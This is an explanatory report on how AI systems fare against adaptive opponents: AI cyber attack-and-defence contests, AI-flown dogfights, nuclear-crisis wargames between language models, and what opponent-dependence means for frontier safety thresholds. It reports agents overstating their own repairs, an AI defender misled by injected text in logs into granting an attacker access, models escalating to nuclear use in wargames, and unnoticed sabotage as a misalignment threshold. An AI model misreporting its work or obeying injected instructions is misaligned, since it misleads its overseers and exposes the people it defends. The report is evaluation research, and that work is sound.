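A contest can also give both sides the same job. In an attack-and-defence contest, each team runs a copy of the same flawed software and must find the flaws, fix them in its own copy and exploit them in its opponent's. Human teams had long played this way before DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first major contest for machines alone, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the programs competed on an isolated, purpose-built network, where they scanned for weaknesses, repaired their own software and attacked one another without human help.

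Language models came to this format later. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches in 2025 on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

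Since both teams used the same model, the matches couldn't show which model was better. The researchers used them to ask whether a model is better at attack or defence. The answer depends on what counts as success:

| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 24% |
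| The same, with no break-in by the opponent | 7 | 15% |

Defence was significantly ahead when repairing one flaw counted as a successful defence. The difference disappeared when the defender also had to keep its services running, because the agents often broke something else while making repairs. Under the strictest definition, attack was ahead by 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4 points in favour of defence to 30 points in favour of attack. The study therefore found no significant advantage for attackers, but it was too small to rule out a large one.

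A fifth definition, which counts a defence as successful whenever the attack fails, would reverse the result again. If 13 teams broke in, the other 33 attacks failed, so 72% of defending teams kept the intruder out. This definition would credit some teams that did nothing to stop the attack. *Cybersecurity AI* notes that it was sometimes unclear whether an attack had failed because of the defence or because the attacker never found the flaw.

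The matches also gave little information about attack. Twelve of the 23 were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag and both kept everything running. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. The other eight went to the team that had done less damage to its own services. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results don't measure fully autonomous play. Nobody can repeat the matches exactly, because Hack The Box has since closed that part of its platform. Draws also dominated the 20-minute matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which set a model called alias1 against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines.

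### CyberArena

The largest contest of this kind so far is CyberArena, by researchers at 2077AI, the University of California and other institutions. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes 466 valid matches among 12 systems. Each system pairs a model with a harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex or Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

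A match has three 20-minute rounds. At the start of each round, the platform places new flags on both sides and cancels any flags captured in the previous round. Repairs carry over, so an attack that worked in one round may fail in the next. Of the 40 tasks, 14 come from well-known human contests and 26 from publicly known flaws in open-source software. A defender may rewrite its code and restart its programs, but automatic checks test whether the service still does everything it should.

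The score gives equal weight to three things:

score = (100/3) · (c + h + u)

Here c is the share of rounds in which a system captures its opponent's flag, h is the share in which it keeps its own flag from being captured, and u measures how well it keeps its service working. A defender therefore loses points for shutting everything down, whereas defenders on the MHBench networks do not.

The formula also fixes the average score when both services always work. Whenever one side captures a flag, the other fails to hold one, so each side's c is one minus the other's h. The two scores then add up to 133 and average 67, whether the players are beginners or experts. A score of 78.6 therefore measures strength relative to the other players, as an Elo rating does.

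GPT-5.6 Sol came first with that score, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, with 68.5. The other nine scored between 56.3 and 67.1. All these systems predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so the ranking is already out of date. The average price of a match didn't follow the ranking. It was $30.60 for Claude Opus 5, $17.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $4.70 for GLM-5.3.

CyberArena fitted a statistical model to the results instead of simply averaging them. The model separately estimates each system's ability to attack, to defend and to keep its service working, and it accounts for task difficulty, the type of flaw, the round and what happened in the previous round. After 48 initial matches, the platform refitted the model following each batch and chose the next pairings by how much information they were likely to add.

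As a check, the designers also fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings, which use only match results. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85. This is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so only about five were reversed. The top two systems were one of these pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher score, but Claude Opus 5 won a larger share of its matches, 86% against 83%. In their eight matches against each other, Claude Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three, which is far too few matches to show which is better.

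Good attackers were usually good defenders. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.85 (unrelated to the other 0.85), so about 72% of the variation in one is associated with variation in the other. With only 12 systems, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.96. But except in cryptography, a system that was especially good at exploiting a particular type of flaw wasn't necessarily good at defending against it.

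Speed may account for part of the correlation, since a fast system can both attack and repair before its opponent does. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to its first repair was 2.3 minutes, compared with medians of 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other systems. In one match, it captured a flag from Claude Opus 4.8 after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own software after 1.2. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two related ones, but waited until minute 18.9 to put all three repairs in place together.

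### Defenders or the clock

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of CyberArena's 40 tasks when working alone on undefended versions, with two attempts at each. In the third round of matches on those 30 tasks, they captured the flag only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively.

The solo test differs from a match in at least three ways besides the absence of a defender, so comparing the two does not establish that defenders stopped between half and two thirds of the attacks.

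Task selection probably explains part of the fall. The 30 tasks are those that each model solved at least once in two attempts, and a model that succeeds 70% of the time on a single attempt has a 91% chance of doing so. The 30 therefore probably include tasks that these models fail fairly often even without a defender. Some of the fall would have appeared if the researchers had just repeated the solo test with one attempt per task.

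Time limits could also make solo and match results differ. A round lasts 20 minutes, and 机器之心 doesn't give a time limit for the solo test. If a model had an hour for that test, some of its solo successes would be too slow to count in a match. But some attacks take less than a minute, and by the third round an attacker has already had 40 minutes to study the same software, so a shortage of time should hurt most in the first round.

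A system in a match also has to divide its time between attacking, making repairs and checking that its service still works.

Some direct evidence suggests that repairs matter. After losing its flag in one round, GPT-5.6 Sol lost it again in the following round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the other systems. All the systems had the same 20 minutes, so the time limit alone can't explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol probably made better repairs, though its attacks may also have forced its opponents to spend more of their time defending.

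The best way to separate the causes would be to change one condition at a time. In an invented example, a model captures 95% of flags alone with unlimited time, 85% alone with 20 minutes, 75% when it also has to defend its own service, and 52% when its opponent makes repairs as well. The time limit would account for 10 points of the drop, divided attention for another 10, and the opponent's repairs for 23. This experiment would be easy to run on an existing platform. A simpler check would be to compare capture rates in the first and third rounds, since both have the same time limit but the third has more repairs.

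### When a good defence doesn't carry over

The results for alias2-mini show that a defence score from one network may be a poor guide to performance on another. When attacking, the model captured none of the 164 flags on the MHBench networks, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67. But when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested it as a defender on two of those networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 almost exactly and finished its initial work in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus took 4 to 15.

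Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that smaller models could be viable defenders in structured environments. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Both models prevented every capture when they controlled all the computers, so the test can't show whether they are equally good. Closing off a known network is also fairly simple if nobody checks whether the services still work.

Defending the company network took more judgement. With alias2-mini as the defender, the attacker took over 11 computers, as many as with no defender. The model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed none of the important passwords, and four hours in, it locked itself out of its own computer. The researchers had developed the defender's instructions with Claude Opus 4.6, so alias2-mini might have done better with instructions written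 for it.

A defence score can also change sharply when only the attacker changes. CAGE 4 is a benchmark for programs that defend a simulated network. Its scores are penalties, so a good score is close to zero. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) ran one trained defender against two attackers under otherwise identical conditions. The defender scored −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against another, called Wrecker. Three published rankings of CAGE 4 defenders use only the standard attacker, and none has a note about this beside it. The benchmark's organisers tested the best entry from each of the top four teams against other attackers, but papers that cite the rankings have tended to omit those tests.

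Skill at attack may not carry over from one test to another either. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on five pieces of software with flaws for which no public solution existed. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 at attack and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. Each used a harness from the same company as in CyberArena, where GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly outscored Claude Opus 5. Each task had a three-hour limit and no opponent working at the same time, so GPT-5.6 Sol's speed would have helped it much less.

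### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Governments and AI companies would like to know whether better models help attackers more than defenders, partly because the answer could affect when they release a model. Heldt and colleagues addressed the question by giving each system two tasks for the same flaw, to exploit it and to repair it without breaking the software:

| Software | Attack score | Repair score |
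|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair was ahead in two cases and attack in three. Repair was also ahead in both environments of a separate set of cryptographic tasks. An average of all these results would mostly reflect which software the researchers happened to choose. They also warn that the difference between the attack and repair scores doesn't measure advantage, because a score of 0.5 represents a different amount of success in each.

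The difference between a model's exploit and repair scores can mislead even when both tasks are pass or fail. On 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The models are nearly equal at repair, so choosing GPT-5.3-Codex over GPT-5.5 would not make anyone's software safer. Subtraction makes GPT-5.3-Codex appear to favour defenders and GPT-5.5 attackers only because GPT-5.3-Codex is worse at attacking.

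Scores also varied widely in *BountyBench* (2025). Its custom-built agents scored between 17.5% and 67.5% at exploiting flaws and between 25% and 60% at repairing them, which the paper describes as relatively balanced.

A repair also has to survive the next attack. In another experiment, Heldt and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play attacker and defender in turn, and the attacker could read each repair before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair broke the software, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds closely enough to tell such wins from successful attacks. In CyberArena, where opponents can reach only each other's running service, defenders that had lost a flag kept the next one in roughly 40% to 55% of rounds. Different rules on what the attacker can see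 and what counts as a win may explain much of the gap between the two results.

Another attack still worked in 92 (18%) of the 524 tests in which a defender had stopped the original attack. Some of these tests ran before the defender had finished its repair, so the rate for finished repairs could be lower. Agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. In nine of the 12 cases in which an agent said it had fully repaired one of the nonpublic flaws, the repair fell short of full marks.

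*Cybersecurity AI* lists the main arguments for expecting AI to favour attackers, which these contests barely test. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to block them all. Organisations such as hospitals can take a long time to install security fixes. An attacker can also fail and try again, whereas a defender has to keep its services reliable. The contests do capture the need for reliability, but they give each side one machine and the same few minutes, which removes the other advantages by design. The researchers accept that their matches don't show what happens in real organisations with old systems.

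The layout of a network can by itself decide whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a defender has a 95% chance of securing each computer. If an attacker can enter through any of 20 computers, the defender secures all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the attacker instead has to get through all 20 in a row, the defender almost never loses. Each side's skill is the same in both networks, so a contest organiser's choice of network largely settles which side will come out ahead.

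These results therefore can't show whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general. They could answer a more limited question, which is whether progress in AI has shifted the balance on a particular set of tasks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect improvements in attack to be matched by equal improvements in defence, because both sides use the same models. Their experiments can't test this, since Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended session. A test would need an older and a newer model in both roles, with the tasks, time limits and access to information kept the same. With invented capture rates, the results might look like this:

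| | Old defender | New defender |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 20% |
| New attacker | 70% | 50% |

The new model is better at both attack and defence. When both sides use it, the capture rate rises from 40% to 50%, so on these tasks progress has helped attackers more. If the rate had fallen to 30%, progress would have helped defenders more. Testing the new attacker only against old defenders would give a rate of 70% and exaggerate the change, although that figure is the relevant one for an organisation that is slow to upgrade.

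CyberArena comes close to having the data needed to tell whether attack or defence improved more between two models. Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness, but the total score gives equal weight to attack and defence, so it doesn't show which improved more. Capture rates for all four pairings, with each model as attacker against each model as defender, would show this.

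## Air combat, drones and wargames

Researchers can rerun a cyber match on a fresh copy of the same software, but a dogfight between real jets takes fuel, airspace, a safety pilot and a willing opponent. Real contests are therefore rare, and a human opponent learns from each one. Air forces also have reasons to keep the results secret. Public evidence on AI pilots is most detailed for simulated fights and gets less detailed as the tests become more realistic.

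### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, DARPA ran a three-day contest for programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* lists eight entrants, ranging from Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees. On the first day, each entrant fought five programs that the host, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), had built. One of these, the "zombie", flew like a cruise missile or a large drone, and others flew like fighter jets. The entrants then played a round robin of 28 pairings. Heron's program won the championship and then beat a human F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0, APL reports.

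The standings combined each entrant's results against APL's programs with its results in a round robin against the other entrants. Every entrant faced the same five APL programs, so those results had a common basis for comparison, while the round-robin results depended on who had entered. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that PhysicsAI was third on combined scores going into the last day, with Aurora close behind. Perspecta Labs' program tried to flee from one of APL's programs on the first day, and the same tactic failed again on the second.

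If Banger and Heron's program had been evenly matched, the program would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights. The 95% interval for its chance of winning a fight runs from 48% to 100%. The five wins are fairly good evidence that the program was better than Banger under these rules, but weak evidence of how much better. They also came against only one pilot, who fought only the champion, so nobody knows where a human would have finished in the round robin.

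Heron's program also had more information than a real pilot would. Justin Mock, a graduate of the Air Force weapons school who co-hosted the event, called the program's aiming "superhuman" but pointed out that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). That made aiming easier, so the score can't show how much of the victory came from better flying. Repeating the fights with delayed and noisy data would have helped to separate the effects of flying skill and perfect information.

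According to Times News (2020), the rules also restricted the jets' other weapons, which left the gun. Fighters normally carry missiles and may fire them before the pilots can see each other, so a gun duel tests only a small part of air combat. DARPA's Dan Javorsek said that the trials were about increasing trust in AI, whoever won the last dogfight. This is a reasonable defence of the event, but the score still doesn't measure strength in combat.

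Banger also faced an unfamiliar style of flying and had only five fights to work it out. An enemy's AI would be unfamiliar too, so a first meeting is a realistic test of how a war might begin. It's a worse guide to later fights, when pilots have had time to share what they've learned. The Go expert who beat KataGo, for example, did so after studying how another program had beaten it.

### The X-62A

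AlphaDogfight was part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A. This is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly, with human pilots on board to take over if needed. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that ACE's developers loaded their programs into the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 test flights that month by AI programs from ACE and from one of its own projects.

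DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the first dogfights in the air between an AI-flown F-16 and one flown by a human, which took place in 2023. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over in 21 test flights. According to Breaking Defense, officials withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security" reasons, and the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said only that the AI "performed well in general". The public record therefore contains no measure of the AI's strength against a human pilot.

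There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed record of which manoeuvres beat the AI would help an adversary find weaknesses. People copied the ring attack on KataGo once it was public. A total of wins and losses would reveal much less.

Officials also argue that the score was never the main result. In The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*, the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, says that focusing on the dogfighting "misses the point". The team used dogfighting as a problem to solve so that it could begin testing autonomous AI in the air. The number of takeovers is more useful than the score for that purpose. But a program can fly safely and lose every fight, so a commander can't use the number of takeovers to decide whether to send it into one.

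### Tests since then

The flights continued in 2024, and in May the X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that it flew at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet. The flight was good evidence of how far Kendall trusted the software, but not of whether it could outfight the other pilot. By September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI systems as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

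The latest X-62A tests partly answer the objection about perfect information. In a series called HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026 and announced in August, AI programs used data from a real infrared sensor to find other aircraft and reach a position from which to intercept them. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. The opponent was a T-38 jet trainer, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The difficulty also depends on what the T-38 did, since an aircraft that flies straight is nearly a static target.

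Other tests in 2026 covered parts of air combat. DARPA (2026) reports that an AI has begun flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, converted under the VENOM programme, which should make more test aircraft available. *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an uncrewed US fighter firing a real air-to-air missile for the first time. A successful launch doesn't show that the aircraft could get into a firing position while an opponent tried to stop it.

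*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, uncrewed fighters running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Executing a tactic correctly is necessary for winning, but how well the tactic works depends on the enemy's response.

Public scores for drones fighting other drones are harder to find. Much of the recent US news is about buying and approving equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who contrasts a "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat". The memo in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) is meant to speed up approvals for weapons that can take out drones. An interceptor's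 success rate applies to the drones it flew against, and may be out of date if the enemy changes its drones before an approval arrives. A useful score would list results by type of target and indicate whether the target tried to escape.

### Few flights, imperfect simulators and opponents who learn

An air force would need about 47 fights against each type of opponent to tell a 70% win rate from a 50% one. Preparing for those fights also takes work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that reviewed the plans for testing a drone controlled by a neural network. The plans had already passed the required safety checks, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

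Simulators can supply an unlimited number of fights, but more fights don't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose an AI pilot wins 80% of 10,000 simulated fights. The margin of error is less than one percentage point, but if the simulator leaves out a delay in the sensors, the real win rate might be 60%. Twenty real fights might not expose the problem, because 12 wins in 20 give a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%, which still includes the simulated rate of 80%.

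The guidebook recommends testing on increasingly realistic substitutes for the intended aircraft, from simulation to small, cheap drones to the X-62A, before testing on the aircraft itself. This helps to find errors in the simulated physics, but not errors in assumptions about the enemy, whose tactics may be secret or not yet invented. American pilots playing the enemy and simulated enemies both fly as the testers think the enemy would.

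Real opponents also change between engagements. They can watch recordings, recover wreckage and practise against a copy of the AI, so its win rate may fall even though it hasn't got worse. Evaluators could measure this by having the same pilots fly several rounds, with time to study the recordings in between, and publishing the results for each round. These results would distinguish a program that wins nine of ten fights in the first round and four of ten in the third from one that wins seven every time, although their averages may be similar. The test can't run for as long as a war, but even three rounds would be more informative than one.

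### What official guidance requires

In 2012, the US Department of Defense wrote that testing would "ensure" that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced that text, specifies adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and asks only for "sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023) calls this a softer requirement. It is softer, but the old requirement was impossible to meet because no amount of testing can rule out every weakness.

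The word "realistic" also excludes some opponents that count toward exploitability, which covers every possible way of playing. Someone has to decide which opponents are realistic, and this is easy to get wrong. Before 2022, few people would have considered an amateur building unusual rings of stones a realistic threat to a superhuman Go program.

The more detailed rules cover opponents in less depth. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in the conditions where troops would use it. It requires independent test data that the developers never see. This suits a program that identifies vehicles in photographs, but not one that has to win dogfights. The manual does require attempts to deceive a system or poison its data, but it excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI until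 test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning produced AlphaStar and is a natural way to train an AI pilot.

The 2025 guidebook, which offers advice for earlier stages of testing, comes closest to the methods described in previous sections. It recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemies, including AI ones, repeatedly probe a system for weaknesses using varied attacks. It also recommends that dedicated teams keep trying to make the system fail after it enters service. The guidebook warns that assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, that the infrastructure is expensive and that repeated tests wear out equipment. Its section on adversarial testing doesn't specify how strong the simulated enemy should be or how much effort to put into the search. Without those two figures, a finding of no serious weakness could come from either a thorough test or a superficial one.

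Other advisers mostly want testing to continue after a system is approved. The Defense Science Board (2024) calls for continuous testing and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests sharing models of the threat with testers early. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2024), expects the side that can improve its software fastest to have the advantage in future conflicts. If that is right, a single score matters less than how quickly a developer can fix a weakness after an enemy finds it.

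### Nuclear crises between language models

A wargame between language models is inexpensive to repeat and harms no one. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three have since been superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

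The models took their turns simultaneously. Each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, up to 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

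Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended. The results between different models were:

| Pairing | Open-ended | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 v Gemini 3 Flash | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 v GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 3–3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash v GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 | 3–3 |

Claude won 67% of its games, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini won 33%. Claude's lead came entirely from its games against Gemini, since the other two pairings ended level. Whether a game had a deadline mattered even more. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline, moving from last place to first. Neither set of results contains a cycle, but the models rank differently in each, so the overall win rates depend on how many games of each kind Payne scheduled.

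Payne's explanation is that GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had plenty of time and became aggressive when it was about to lose. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest escalation level was 175, which involves nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, which is beyond threatening a strategic strike. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier empty threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

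The pattern is plausible, but the sample is small. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins and losses would still split this unevenly by chance about 6% of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change. Playing each scenario both with and without its deadline would show whether the deadline was responsible.

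Accidents may also have affected the results. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times on the final turn against Gemini, because an accident had escalated a lesser action. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint in one of these games. But its last signal and its chosen action were both 725, so the accident accounts for the whole gap between what it announced and what happened. GPT-5.2 might have won both games without the accidents, but if it had lost them, its record in games with deadlines would have been 4–4.

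The models' apparent personalities also came partly from their instructions. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", and Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool. However, in at least one of the games where it wrote this, Gemini was playing the state whose leader the simulation had introduced as unpredictable.

### What winning means when both sides can lose

Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner. Most ended in a knockout, and the rest went to the side that was ahead at the end. The scoring is therefore zero-sum, but a nuclear crisis is not, because both countries can be destroyed. The scoring also counts a victory by patient pressure the same as one that follows a nuclear exchange.

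A small invented game shows how much this matters. Each side either holds back or escalates, and the table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row:

| | Opponent holds back | Opponent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −1 |
| Escalate | +1 | −10 |

Suppose a tournament records only which player did better and counts a draw as half a win. Escalating then earns a full win against a restrained opponent and half a win against one that also escalates, while holding back earns half a win against the first and none against the second. Escalating therefore has the higher win rate whatever the mix of opponents. By actual payoffs, however, it is better only if fewer than one opponent in ten also escalates. A ranking by wins would put escalation, the more dangerous strategy, first even in a pool where it was ruinous.

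The win rates should therefore be read alongside Payne's figures on nuclear use. Claude, the overall winner, used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war, while Gemini chose it once. None of the models used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. This is less surprising if they treated the exercise as a contest to win, because preventing a war by making a concession would not count as a win.

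A fuller score would report how often each model won without nuclear weapons, how often it lost without them, and how often either side used them. Combining these into one number requires deciding how bad a nuclear war is compared with losing a territorial dispute, and that choice could easily reverse the ranking. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a nuclear war −100 to both sides. A model that wins 60% of its games, loses 20% and ends up in a nuclear war in the other 20% averages about −20, while one that wins 45%, loses 54% and ends up in a nuclear war in 1% averages about −1.

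Games between copies of the same model are also more informative in a crisis simulation than in a zero-sum contest, because a crisis can end well or badly for both copies. When Claude played itself, the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended in a knockout on turn 7. Gemini's game against itself reached that level on turn 1 and lasted nine turns, while GPT-5.2's reached it on turn 6 and lasted 40. Each model played itself only once, so these differences could be luck. But the games would be easy to repeat, and two governments might well consult the same model in a real crisis.

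## What opponent-dependence means for safety evaluations

AI developers use tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. They usually want to show that the model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a well-run company's network. If the dangerous thing is a contest, a short argument suggests that the tests show less than this:

1. The safety claim is that a system can't do X.
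2. X is a contest with an opponent who reacts, so the system's success depends on the opponent.
3. The test used particular opponents, or none at all.
4. The test therefore supports only a claim about those opponents.

The claim in the first step is that R(S, o), the chance that system S succeeds at X against opponent o, is close to zero for every opponent S might meet, but a test measures it for only a few of them.

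Only some dangers depend on an opponent. Whether a model's safeguards can stop a determined stranger from getting the recipe for a nerve agent depends on the stranger, but whether the model knows the recipe does not.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, since a model that fails against ten defenders will probably fail against an eleventh of the same kind. But the developer still needs a reason to think other kinds of opponent wouldn't change the result, and more tests of the same kind don't provide one. For example, KataGo played ordinary games for years without any sign that it would lose to a program that human amateurs can beat.

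It also matters whether the system attacks or defends. The developer of an attacking system should worry about the weakest defender it could meet, and can test it against an even weaker one. For a defending system, the worry is the strongest attacker it could meet, and nobody can be sure of having found that attacker.

### Which thresholds mention the target's defences

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches Critical.

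OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds both refer to the target's defences. According to *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model is High if it can develop remote attacks that exploit unknown flaws in "well-defended systems", or if it gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" given only a general goal.

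A hardened system is difficult to break into, but it may still be a static target. Zero Energy, for example, had strong security controls but no active defender. The clearest reference to an active defender is the word "stealthy" in the definition of High, because an attacker needs stealth only if someone may be watching. The definition of Critical doesn't include that word, so a model could apparently qualify as Critical without having to avoid detection.

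*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one extremely high. Some of the vagueness comes from opponent-dependence. "Well-defended" could mean a locked-down server or a server with a skilled team watching it, and a model might be able to break into the first but not the second.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks that AI could enable, for example by making them much easier for malicious people to start or by greatly increasing their impact. This description doesn't specify how well the target is defended, but anyone estimating the impact still has to assume some level of defense.

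In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when the evidence comes from tests without defenders, because it lets a developer take precautions without first proving that the model would beat a security team. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework that defines these thresholds, so their wording may soon change.

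Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and doesn't define any of these by a target's cyber defences. For misaligned systems, however, the policy suggests showing that a model can't carry out irreversible sabotage. It says this would generally mean unnoticed sabotage, and whether anyone notices depends on who is checking.

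Anthropic also aims to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This standard is useful because it specifies the opponents, but it becomes easier to meet if the best participants leave. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard on biological and chemical weapons but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

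### Whether an undefended test is conservative

The main reply to the argument is that testing a model without defenders is conservative. If it can't break into a network that nobody is watching, it surely can't break into the same network when someone is. In the earlier notation,

R(S, defender) ≤ R(S, nobody)

so if the model almost never succeeds on the undefended network, it will almost never succeed on the defended one either. The developer has already tested it against the easiest opponent.

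This is a good reply under two conditions, either of which can fail: the model has at least as much time, help and equipment in the test as a real attacker would give it, and nothing the defender does can help the attacker.

Tests often give a model too little opportunity to show what it can do. If a model fails all ten of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Someone may also build a better harness after the test. When eight models on the Game Arena platform got an improved harness, all eight rose in the ratings.

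Adding an AI defender can also make a network less secure. The defender typically has administrator passwords, and it reads logs, emails and other text that an attacker can partly write. An attacker who misleads the defender can use its access to get in. Suppose an attacking model breaks into an undefended network 5% of the time. The company adds an AI defender that stops four in five ordinary attacks, but the attacker misleads it 10% of the time and then always gets in. The attacker's success rate rises from 5% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the prompt-injection results below show that misleading an AI agent is often possible.

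Whether a defense succeeds also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders kept the intruder out of one network by making every server unreachable. This would have stopped an attacker from stealing data, but it also took the company offline, so an attacker who wanted only that would have succeeded without breaking in.

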